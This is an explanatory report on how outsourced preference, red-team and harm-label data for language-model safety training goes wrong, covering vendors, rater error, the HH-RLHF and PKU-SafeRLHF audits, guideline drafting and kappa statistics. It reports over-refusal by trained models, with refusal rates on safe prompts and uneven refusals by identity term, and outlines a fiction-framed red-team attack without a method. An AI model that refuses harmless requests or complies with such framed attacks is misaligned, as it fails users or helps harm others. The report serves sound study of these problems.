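# Quality failures in outsourced preference and safety data

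## What laboratories buy and how it can be wrong

Preference and safety data are records of human judgement that AI developers use to shape a language model's behaviour. A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet will continue whatever a user types, which may not answer the user's question. Developers therefore train it further, in stages called post-training, to answer helpfully and to decline requests that could hurt someone. Most judgements about what is helpful or could hurt someone can't be made by an automatic test, so developers pay people to make them.

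In this report, a laboratory is the developer that orders the data and trains on it, and raters are the people who compare, label, write and review. Most raters do not work for the laboratory. It commonly buys from a vendor, a company that recruits raters, manages their work and sells the resulting data. Careful and careless judgements arrive in the same file format, so the laboratory cannot tell them apart by format.

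### The four products

The examples that follow are invented, and all of them concern household chemicals.

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One answer names bleach and ammonia and explains that they give off a toxic gas when mixed. The other declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. If a rater chooses the first, the pair trains the model slightly against over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than the other one, so two bad answers can still make a useful pair.

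A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. For example, when a user reports that she has mixed two cleaners and her eyes sting, the rater writes the reply a good assistant would give, telling her to leave the room, rinse her eyes and call a poisons line. Training makes the model more likely to produce each part of that reply, so it learns the tone, the length and any mistakes along with the advice.

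In a red-team dialogue, a rater tries to get the model to give a harmful answer. The rater might claim to be writing a thriller, spend five turns on the plot, and then ask how the villain could gas a flat without alerting the neighbours. The transcript shows the laboratory where the model's safeguards fail. On its own it is poor training data, because a model that imitated the replies in a successful attack would learn to comply. Someone has to judge the model's replies or write better ones.

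A harm label records a judgement that a prompt or answer is harmful or safe, sometimes with a category and a severity. The question about mixing cleaners gets the label "safe", and the villain's request gets "harmful", with the category "chemical" and the severity "high". Laboratories can use these labels to train filters, select training data, and teach a model which requests to answer and which to refuse.

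Demand for the four kinds of data has diverged. Lambert judges that machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. In academic studies of preference pairs, AI judgements do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

### What training does with a preference pair

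The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, puts a second model between the raters and the model that users will meet. This reward model is a language model with a changed output. In place of the next word it returns one number, a score for an answer to a given prompt. During its training, software runs both answers of a pair through it and converts the gap between the scores into a probability that a rater would prefer the chosen one:

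P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected answer.

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Each pair's effect on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair that agrees with the current scores hardly changes them, while a pair that contradicts them, such as an easy case with a wrong label, changes them considerably.

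The model then writes answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No rater looks at these answers. The reward model extrapolates from the pairs it was trained on, so a quirk in those pairs can affect answers on subjects that none of them covered.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The software keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For each answer in a pair it computes a ratio, the probability under the current model divided by the probability under the frozen copy. The quantity d in the formula above becomes

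d = β × [log(ratio for the chosen answer) − log(ratio for the rejected answer)],

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start both ratios equal 1, d is zero, and every pair sits at 50%. Training then widens the gap. Oddly, it often does so by making both answers less probable and the rejected one much less so, and Lambert notes that the practical effect of this is not well known.

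Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better than DPO, and that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. The standard form of both methods ignores how strongly a rater preferred one answer to the other. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. Anthropic reduced these ratings to chosen and rejected before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

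### From laboratory to rater

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI laboratories. Between such a vendor and its raters there is also a work platform, the software in which tasks appear and answers go in. The vendor may run it, or the laboratory may. A typical division of knowledge and money looks like this:

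| Party | Guidelines | Money | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Agrees them with the vendor | Pays the vendor under a contract | The delivered data and its effect on the model |
| Vendor | Has them in full and passes them on | Receives the contract price and pays raters | The data, and raters' conduct through monitoring |
| Work platform | Displays them beside the task | Belongs to the vendor or the laboratory, or charges for use | Whatever its operator has chosen to log |
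| Rater | Reads the part for the task | Earns an hourly or per-task rate | Own tasks, and other people's if employed as a reviewer |

Workers at the bottom of the supply chain see little of it. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for Mercor. Each task took several hours. Monitoring software ran on her computer, and she did not know whose model she was training. A Chinese translation of the feature, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), gives more detail. A separate recruiting firm had posted the job advertisement, managers referred to the laboratory only as "the client", and her finished tasks went to other workers for review. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor soon announced that it was over.

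For data quality, the important part is that raters cannot contact the customer. A rater who finds the guidelines unclear has to hope that a manager at the vendor knows the answer or asks. Managers can also pass down wrong information. Futurism's *Short Changed*, relaying Business Insider, describes a Mercor project for Meta that had about 5,000 raters at its peak. One contractor recalled hearing repeatedly, shortly before Mercor shut the project down, how happy the client was and that the work would run to the end of the year.

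Laboratories, in turn, see little of the people who do the work. Anthropic is fairly open that it buys this work. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document on safety and testing that accompanies a release), quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and says that its procurement contracts include standards for their treatment. Anthropic had already listed labelling services and paid contractors as data sources for Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. But it leaves the choosing and vetting of workers to outside vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing an Anthropic risk report, says that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April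 2026 and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The total, about 2,700 exchanges per person, is far more than any laboratory's staff could read.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert says that laboratories normally don't share their instructions to raters outside their own circle. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert hosts a recovered copy. Without the instructions, outsiders can't check whether a trained model does what the raters were supposed to reward. Lambert calls that link largely unaudited.

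### An ordinary contract

Nathan Lambert, who has bought human data at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the process in unusual detail in his book. In his example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and the data might arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, with more of it coming late in the contract. Larger contracts vary substantially.

He also says one piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Dividing $500,000 by $1 to $10 per comparison gives 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, or very roughly 8,000 to 80,000 a week. No laboratory checks that many by hand before the next batch arrives, so laboratories have to check a sample.

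The same prices can be used to estimate how much of a rater's time each comparison buys. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on the job board's own count of 3,262 advertised rates. At $50 an hour, a $10 comparison pays for twelve minutes of work and a $1 comparison for 72 seconds, before the vendor takes its share. This is a rough estimate because the rates are advertised and cover every sort of AI training job, including specialist work that pays far better than labelling harm.

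Before the first delivery, the laboratory and the vendor agree on guidelines, which are detailed and cover many corner cases. The laboratory also needs its training and evaluation software ready, because it finds problems in a batch partly by training on it, and the vendor can fix only the problems reported to it in time. The first weeks are for calibration. Lambert expects the laboratory to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones, and vendors often discount them.

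The goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by week four or five. This goal concerns the model's scores, which can rise even when the data contains a consistent fault. Lambert does not say when the quality of the labels settles, and adds that teams miss the goal fairly often. An inexperienced team may reach the last weeks with no improvement and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. The timeline is one informed practitioner's illustration and is not based on a survey of contracts.

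A bad batch is expensive for two reasons. Comparisons work best when both answers come from the current model or a closely related one, so they become less useful as the model changes. A laboratory that rejects a week's delivery therefore cannot simply order the same data again next quarter. Demonstrations do not have this problem and are less urgent to buy. The customer's bargaining position can also be weak. Good vendors have more demand than their raters can meet, and they favour customers with large budgets and famous names. Customers have to reserve mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which vendors did not deliver what they had contracted to provide until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks laboratories probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost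 of the business.

### Four ways for one row to be wrong

The earlier pair about cleaning products could be delivered with its labels reversed, so that the refusal is "chosen" and the useful warning is "rejected". That row could have come about in at least four ways, and a repair that suits one of them can be useless or harmful for another.

The rater may have meant to pick the warning and clicked on the wrong side. Slips like this are random errors, which follow no pattern across the data. Having several raters judge each item reduces them. If three raters each get one item in ten wrong, independently of each other, a majority vote gets only 2.8% wrong, at three times the price.

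Systematic errors are wrong labels that share a cause and are wrong in the same direction. For example, if the guidelines say "no information about dangerous chemicals", every rater on a project might reject every answer that mentions ammonia. Majority voting can't correct this, because the raters all give the same wrong label. The model will also learn a consistent mistake more readily than scattered ones, because the consistent mistake follows a rule. The laboratory has to find the cause, rewrite the instruction and have the affected items labelled again.

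Guidelines are only one source of systematic error. Lambert lists several habits of raters that pass into models, including preferring long answers and certain formatting, giving too much weight to an answer's opening words, and favoring answers that flatter or agree with the user. Flattery is a particular problem because few laboratories would think to mention it in their instructions.

A third possibility is that nobody made the judgement. The rater may have clicked at random to get through the queue, or pasted both answers into a chatbot and copied its verdict. Such work is fabricated, and better guidelines would not prevent it. The remedy is to find the worker or account responsible, remove everything it produced, and stop paying it. Fabrication is hard to spot because it has no characteristic look. Random clicks resemble honest mistakes, while a chatbot's verdicts are fluent and consistent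 and may pass for the work of an excellent rater.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data is the reverse. The same book lists human habits that bias the data, so "low bias" calls for some caution, but the direction of the comparison seems right. A laboratory that unknowingly buys chatbot verdicts pays a dollar or more for something it could have generated for under a cent, and takes on the machine biases it was paying people to avoid.

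Finally, a label may reflect the rater's considered view. Some people think that an assistant which children also use should not explain how to make a toxic gas, even as a warning. They have read the guidelines, which do not settle the matter, and they would give the same answer next week. In such a case there is no correct label. A majority vote would delete the minority view and record more certainty than the raters had, and a vendor that scores raters by how often they match the majority would penalize them for considered judgments. The laboratory can make a policy decision and add it to the guidelines, keep both labels, or leave the pair out. In Lambert's lecture, whether disagreement among raters is noise or signal is still an open question.

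### Kappa

The usual first check on any of this is to give the same items to two raters and count how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" tends to be. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and it can fall below zero.

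Two raters might read the same 100 answers and each mark 20 as harmful, with 10 marked by both. They then agree on 80 answers, 10 harmful and 70 safe. If each had instead assigned 20 "harmful" labels at random, both would be expected to say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the answers and "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for 68% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Kappa fits the purpose better than raw agreement because the laboratory is paying to find harmful answers, and the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them flagged.

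Kappa measures only agreement between raters. Accidental errors and honest disagreement both lower it, and the score doesn't show which is the cause. Raters who misread the guidelines in the same way can score very well, and two raters who paste every item into the same chatbot may score close to 1.

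## Writing harm guidelines that raters can apply

Raters who receive no definition of harm have to supply their own. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). The data is old and came from much weaker models than today's, but researchers still train on it. Outsiders also have little newer to inspect, because laboratories keep their current guidelines private.

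### A dataset without a definition of harm

Anthropic gave its raters two tasks. In the first, they asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at every turn. In the second, called red-teaming, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful answer. The conversation continued from whichever answer they picked, so the red-team dialogues became more harmful as they went on. The answer the rater passed over became the "chosen" one in the training pair, whether or not the rater thought it was good.

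For the helpfulness task, raters received a page of instructions and worked examples, including one about never rewarding an assistant that invents the price of a flight. For the red-team task, they saw a short pop-up with instructions to make the assistant behave badly and say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, and they decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

Partway through, Anthropic sent a group of selected raters a Slack message with further suggestions. One was to treat factual inaccuracy as harmful, or perhaps only confident inaccuracy. Another was to ask the model why machine screws matter when cooking pasta and see whether its answer corrected the false premise. After that message, a rater could reasonably mark an answer as more harmful because it got a fact about pasta wrong. A rater who had missed the message, or done the task before it was sent, probably would not.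 A pair marked only "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't show which meaning of harm the rater used.

Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, and they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They screened raters for writing quality but not for label quality. When they later compared labels on a sample of pairs, raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of them.

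### What the "harmless" answers contained

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read answers presented as harmless in the dataset. They sorted 400 conversations into three recurring categories, then hand-labelled a random sample of about 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen answers.

Only 11.8% of the answers were acceptable, meaning the assistant either declined or explained what was wrong with the request and offered advice. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, and did no harm because the model had failed by repeating the question, saying it did not understand, or printing gibberish. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The "harmless" answer asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead, and the rejected answer suggests also accusing the man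 of an earlier killing.

The authors labelled the items themselves, one person per item. When they relabelled 400 items, kappa was a moderate 0.50, but the number of harmful answers hardly changed (162 in one round and 170 in the other). So the shares are more stable than any single label. The 11.8% may still be a little low, because some of the "attacks" were innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward, and plain answers to these don't clearly fit any of the three categories.

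Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that raters preferred a failed answer to a toxic one. But Anthropic had asked raters to pick the worse answer, so if one was toxic and the other gibberish, they were right to pick the toxic one. Most of what the audit found is therefore not rater error. Picking the worse of two answers could not establish that either was safe, and with the models of the time, often neither answer was good.

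The attacks also varied widely in seriousness. The prompts were grouped into ten topics, including racist language, theft, pranks, privacy, drugs and violence. One rater asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, while other prompts involved bestiality and violent crime. Without severity labels, training gives mild and serious pairs the same weight.

### What models learned from it

To test what models learn from this data, the study trained three older models that had received little or no safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers, then went through DPO on the pairs. The study used three versions of the data: the helpfulness half alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms such as "Muslim" or "young". The models were then tested on XSTest, which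 has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

In each cell below, the first figure is the refusal rate on safe prompts and the second the rate on unsafe ones.

| Base model | Helpfulness half only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
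| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

After training on the full dataset, all three models refused unsafe requests fairly often, but they also refused a sixth to a third of the safe ones. Over-refusal also varied with the group of people a prompt mentioned. The test inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the prompts with "African American" and 88% with "Hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". The pattern roughly follows the data, where "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpfulness half and terms like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team half.

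Refusals were counted by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models apologised often. When one was asked how to terminate a contract, it replied that it was sorry and did not understand the question. That counts as a refusal, though it looks more like imitation of the failed answers that make up 44.5% of the "harmless" choices. Removing the identity terms lowered over-refusal in two of the three models, but it also made all three less likely to refuse unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement comes from the models refusing less overall.

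No one collected the same conversations under a written definition of harm, which would have isolated the effect of the instructions. I doubt a definition alone would have fixed the uneven refusals. Those seem to come from which groups the raters mentioned when they attacked the model, and commissioning harmless prompts that mention the same groups would fix that.

### "Safer" is not "safe"

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which score should separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

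Absolute labels supply the missing boundary. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, had raters label each answer safe or unsafe, and separately say which of two answers was safer. From these labels they trained a model that scores harm. Its training includes, for each answer, the penalty

log(1 + e^(−s × C)),

where C is the harm score and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. An answer with a score of 3 adds a penalty of about 0.05 if its label is "harmful" and 3.05 if it is "harmless". Training therefore pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

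One pair in their dataset shows the difference. A user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers recommend targeted phishing emails. Both answers have the highest severity label, but the second is also marked as less harmful. The comparison is valid, but it becomes a bad training example when somebody renames "less harmful" as "chosen" and leaves out the two "unsafe" labels.

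Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, needed pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so they had GPT-4o-mini judge every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. They kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

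They describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", which is too strong. Their own totals are enough to work out how the pairs divide, assuming the filter removed nothing for other reasons:

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (reversed) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

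Few labels in either dataset are actually reversed. In nearly all the discarded pairs, both answers are unsafe or both are safe, and the rater may have compared them correctly.

The 87.2% figure for HH-RLHF is also weak evidence about mistakes in harm labels, because most of the pairs behind it are probably helpfulness pairs. Kumar and colleagues started from 49,388 single-turn pairs, but the audit found only 44,849 pairs in the dataset's entire red-team half. At least 4,500 of theirs must therefore be ordinary helpfulness pairs, even if every red-team dialogue had only one turn, and most dialogues were longer. If single-turn pairs are equally common in both halves, about 36,000 of the 49,388 are helpfulness pairs. Common topics in the helpfulness half include cooking and holidays, where both answers will nearly always be safe. The judge also found only 6.6% of chosen answers unsafe, compared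 with the 43.7% that the audit found in the red-team half, which fits a subset made up mostly of helpfulness data.

The PKU-SafeRLHF figure of 82.2% fits the question better, but it's oddly high. Ji and colleagues report that about half of the answers in their dataset are unsafe, while GPT-4o-mini classified about 90% of the chosen and rejected answers combined as unsafe. The 43,452 pairs may not be representative of the full 166,800 comparisons, or the judge may have been stricter than the raters. I wouldn't apply 82.2% to the whole dataset.

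On 200 answers that two of the authors also labelled, the judge agreed with them 93% of the time. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers that it passed as safe, which is some evidence against the second explanation for the PKU-SafeRLHF gap. The judge labelled 100 answers safe, so 13% of those verdicts were wrong, and at that rate the 87.2% would fall to about 76%. This correction is probably too large, because the check used hostile benchmark prompts and outputs from newer models, and a judge is less likely to miss danger in a recipe.

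### Choices in drafting

Newer instructions can leave gaps too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, warns that raters with underspecified instructions may fall back on personal biases, and that the resulting model can become overcautious or judgemental. In one experiment, some raters ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no use to anyone outside the United States. The paper doesn't say how many raters did this, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure an error rate. The raters were plainly trying to help, and one more sentence in the guidelines about what to do when the user's country is unknown might have prevented the mistake.

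Mu and colleagues assume that a laboratory has settled two documents before it collects any data: a content policy that defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy that defines the right kind of reply to each. The right reply may be to comply, to refuse briefly, or, for something like self-harm, to decline while acknowledging how the user feels. Separating the policies matters because a rater can judge a request correctly and still not know what a good reply looks like. Mu and colleagues' content policy also has categories for borderline requests that the model should comply with, such as classifying a hateful text.

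"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" also replaces broad judgements with small yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology or criticises the user. Language models answered these more accurately than they rated a whole reply against a long policy. I expect the same of people, but the paper tested models. Its rule-based method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The method replaced the raters as well as their instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better wording.

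The form should normally ask for an absolute harm label first and a comparison second. The comparison is still useful because it ranks answers that share a label. There is also some evidence for judging harm separately from helpfulness. When Ji and colleagues trained three models on separate judgements of the two, the trained models beat their starting versions on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons. With one combined judgement, the range was 86.1% to 88.6%. The training algorithm also differed, so the separate judgements may not explain the difference.

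A comparison form should also let raters reject both answers. Anthropic's helpfulness instructions told raters to press a button near the middle of the scale if both answers had serious problems, and the dataset left out pairs with the weakest preference. That keeps some bad pairs out of training, but it doesn't distinguish two terrible answers from two excellent ones. With a "both unacceptable" button, the laboratory can identify the terrible pairs and use them as harm labels, or pay someone to write a better reply. Hurried raters may press the button to avoid comparing the answers, so it should open a short question about what is wrong with each one.

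Severity levels are harder to write than they look. Ji and colleagues define three, largely by who would have to respond. Minor harm needs only simple personal measures and breaks no law. Moderate harm calls for government or professional help, and severe harm for national or international resources. In their handbook, they describe a case in which a model advises a pupil to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. They grade this as minor on the grounds that the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life. But the beating is obviously illegal, and the severity table limits "minor" to harm that breaks no law. A careful rater who reads both the table and the example can't tell which to follow.

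Worked cases are useful when they fall near the boundary between harmful and acceptable. Few raters need help to see that a peaceful conversation is safer than an iron rod. A disputed case would help them more. In one, a model said it would support Black Lives Matter more readily if the movement were less confrontational, and one of the audit's authors called this harmful while another found it acceptable. The guidelines should give the ruling on such a case and the reason for it, so that raters can apply the same reasoning to other political questions.

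Examples can also become outdated. Another one in the PKU-SafeRLHF handbook uses the category "negative pessimism" and the severity level "major harm", neither of which appears in the final lists. They look like leftovers from an earlier draft. Version numbers are a simple protection against this, provided that every row records the version its rater used. Suppose a rule changes after 40,000 comparisons and affects 3,000 of them. Lambert gives a typical price of $1 to $10 per comparison, so redoing the affected rows would cost $3,000 to $30,000, compared with $40,000 to $400,000 for all of them. A laboratory that can't tell which rows followed which rule has to pay the larger sum or train on data that mixes the two rules.

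Raters will keep finding cases that the guidelines don't cover, so someone has to rule on them. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its selected raters on Slack, which is workable with a few dozen people who all read the channel. It would not work for a vendor with thousands of raters who have no contact with the laboratory. Those raters need a button that removes the item from the queue and sends it to a named person at the laboratory. That person's ruling should go into the next version of the guidelines as a dated case, and someone should check whether earlier items need relabelling.

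### One vague rule, rewritten

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a short prompt for judging harm, which asks of an answer, "Does it aid in a dangerous or illegal act?" The prompt was for a language model, but instructions to people are often worded similarly. The trouble is that a warning about bleach and ammonia, or a chemistry textbook, might aid a dangerous act if the reader is malicious.

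Here is an invented replacement for the part of that question which concerns household chemicals:

1. Label each answer on its own before you compare the two.
2. Mark an answer "unsafe" if it helps the reader expose another person to a toxic gas by giving amounts, a place to release it, or a way to stop people noticing or leaving.
3. Mark an answer "safe" if it only names products that people should not mix, explains the danger, describes symptoms or gives first aid. Do this even if the user sounds hostile.
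4. Ignore the setting. Fiction, research and jokes do not change the label.
5. Mark refusals and nonsense "safe", and record how useful they are under the separate helpfulness question.
6. Grade an unsafe answer by the worst likely result of following it: "medium" for an injury that heals, "high" for lasting injury or death.
7. If both answers are unsafe, press "both unacceptable". If rules 2 and 3 both seem to fit, press "needs a ruling" and move on.

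The cases that go with it might look like this:

| Request | Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaners are dangerous to mix? | Names bleach and ammonia and warns of the gas | Safe, useful | Rule 3 |
| Which cleaners are dangerous to mix? | Declines to discuss chemicals | Safe, not useful | Rule 5; this is over-refusal |
| How does my thriller's villain gas a flat? | Describes the smell and the panic, with no method | Safe, useful | Gives nothing listed in rule 2 |
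| How does my thriller's villain gas a flat? | Gives amounts and a hiding place | Unsafe, high | Rules 2, 4 and 6 |
| How does my thriller's villain gas a flat? | Doesn't understand the question | Safe, not useful | Rule 5 |

A rater can apply this without knowing any chemistry, and the last row separates failed answers from proper refusals, which HH-RLHF mixed together. Some cases will still be unclear. For example, an answer might warn against mixing cleaners and add that the gas builds up faster in a closed bathroom. That detail gives readers a good reason to open a window, but it also tells them where the gas would do more harm. The laboratory might rule the detail safe when the answer presents it as a reason to ventilate, add the case to the next version of the guidelines, and search the earlier data rows for answers that mention closed rooms.

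The rule is also narrow. It doesn't cover whether the first-aid advice is correct, and a full set of guidelines would need a similar page for each kind of harm. Raters paid per task lose money when they read long guidelines, which is a good reason to show each rater only the pages for the task at hand.

### The case for leaving harm undefined

Some of the arguments for Anthropic's approach still hold. A definition replaces many people's views with those of whoever drafted it, including their mistakes. Raters working without a definition may also notice harms that no drafter thought of. The 2022 data also worked, up to a point. A reward model trained on it picked the better answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and assistants trained using such models were useful and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

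The claim about diversity is weaker than it sounds. When Anthropic selected its most prolific raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. All raters recruited through its main platform were in the United States, and none of the 28 selected raters who answered a demographic survey was 55 or older. The wisdom of crowds also depends on many people judging the same thing, but the person who wrote a conversation normally judged it alone. The reward model could average over similar conversations, but it could not detect that one rater counted factual errors as harm and another did not. Chehbouni and colleagues add that, because of the vagueness, the data did not distinguish trivial harms from grave ones.

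Much of the dispute goes away if the laboratory treats attacking the model and labelling as separate jobs. The instructions for attacking can stay loose, perhaps with a quota for neglected topics, since a red-teamer who follows a list will find only what is on it. The labels need a shared meaning because the training software will treat them as if they had one. Bai and colleagues came to think that having raters steer towards the worse answer had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters pick the better one.

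## Measuring agreement on harm labels

A laboratory can check whether raters apply its guidelines consistently by comparing their labels on the same items. The result is easy to misread when harmful items are rare. To learn why raters disagreed, the laboratory has to read the disputed items and sometimes show them to the raters again.

### Running the check

The laboratory sends a share of each batch to two raters. Duplicating 5% of a batch of 20,000 items gives 1,000 items with two labels each. The duplicates should look like any other task, and the second rater should see neither the first label nor the name of the model that wrote the answer. The laboratory should also rotate the pairings, because if the same two people always share items, it can't tell which of them labels differently from the other raters.

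Duplicating a purely random 5% of answers yields too few harmful ones to measure agreement in each harm category. If 4% of the answers are harmful, 1,000 duplicates include about 40 harmful ones, or an average of four for each of ten categories. The laboratory can add duplicates from small categories and from items that the first rater marked harmful. It should keep the random sample too, since harm that the first rater missed is likely to turn up only there.

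The next step is to calculate agreement for each harm category, with a margin of error. James (2026) calls such margins essential in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. The margins are wide for small categories. Someone then reads the disputed items, sorted by category, rater, and which rater labeled them "harmful".

Comparing each rater's labels can change the explanation for low agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% in the third round of labelling, when a new rater joined. The new rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. This breakdown suggests that one rater had a much lower threshold, though it can't show whose threshold was right. A manager who saw only the average agreement might have blamed the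 guidelines instead.

### Why rare harm distorts the numbers

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected answers from seven open-weight models and had two people label 1,050 of the answers for whether they complied with a malicious request. One rater marked 161 answers harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the answers and disagreed on the other 78. Adding 161 and 103 counts the answers both raters flagged twice and the disputed ones once, so both flagged (264 − 78) / 2 = 93 answers.

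| | B: harmful | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| A: safe | 10 | 879 |

The two raters agreed on almost 93% of answers, mostly because there were 879 that neither flagged. Of the 171 answers that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on 93, or 54%. Raw agreement can be even higher for a rater who does no work. In the full collection of 41,944 answers, an AI judge found 3.66% harmful, so someone who marked every answer "safe" without reading it would have agreed with the judge 96% of the time.

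That person's kappa would be zero, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For raters A and B it is 0.664, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way. But kappa also varies with the share of answers that are harmful, even when the raters' skill stays the same. The rows below show this for two raters who each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, assuming their mistakes are independent. Only the share of harmful answers changes between rows.

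| Answers truly harmful | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 0.72 | 95% |
| 15% | 89% | 71% | 0.63 | 76% |
| 4% | 90% | 85% | 0.36 | 43% |
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 0.13 | 15% |

As harm becomes rarer, two raters who label most items "safe" will agree more often by chance. That narrows the gap between chance and perfect agreement, so the same few mistakes lower kappa more. James calls this the "kappa paradox", where kappa is low even though the raters nearly always agree.

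Some measures avoid this fall. The prevalence-adjusted kappa that Mishra and colleagues also report is twice the raw agreement minus one, which assumes 50% agreement by chance. For A and B, it is 0.851. Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable with lopsided labels, is about 0.90. A vendor could therefore truthfully report agreement on the same 1,050 answers as 54%, 0.66, 0.85 or 0.90.

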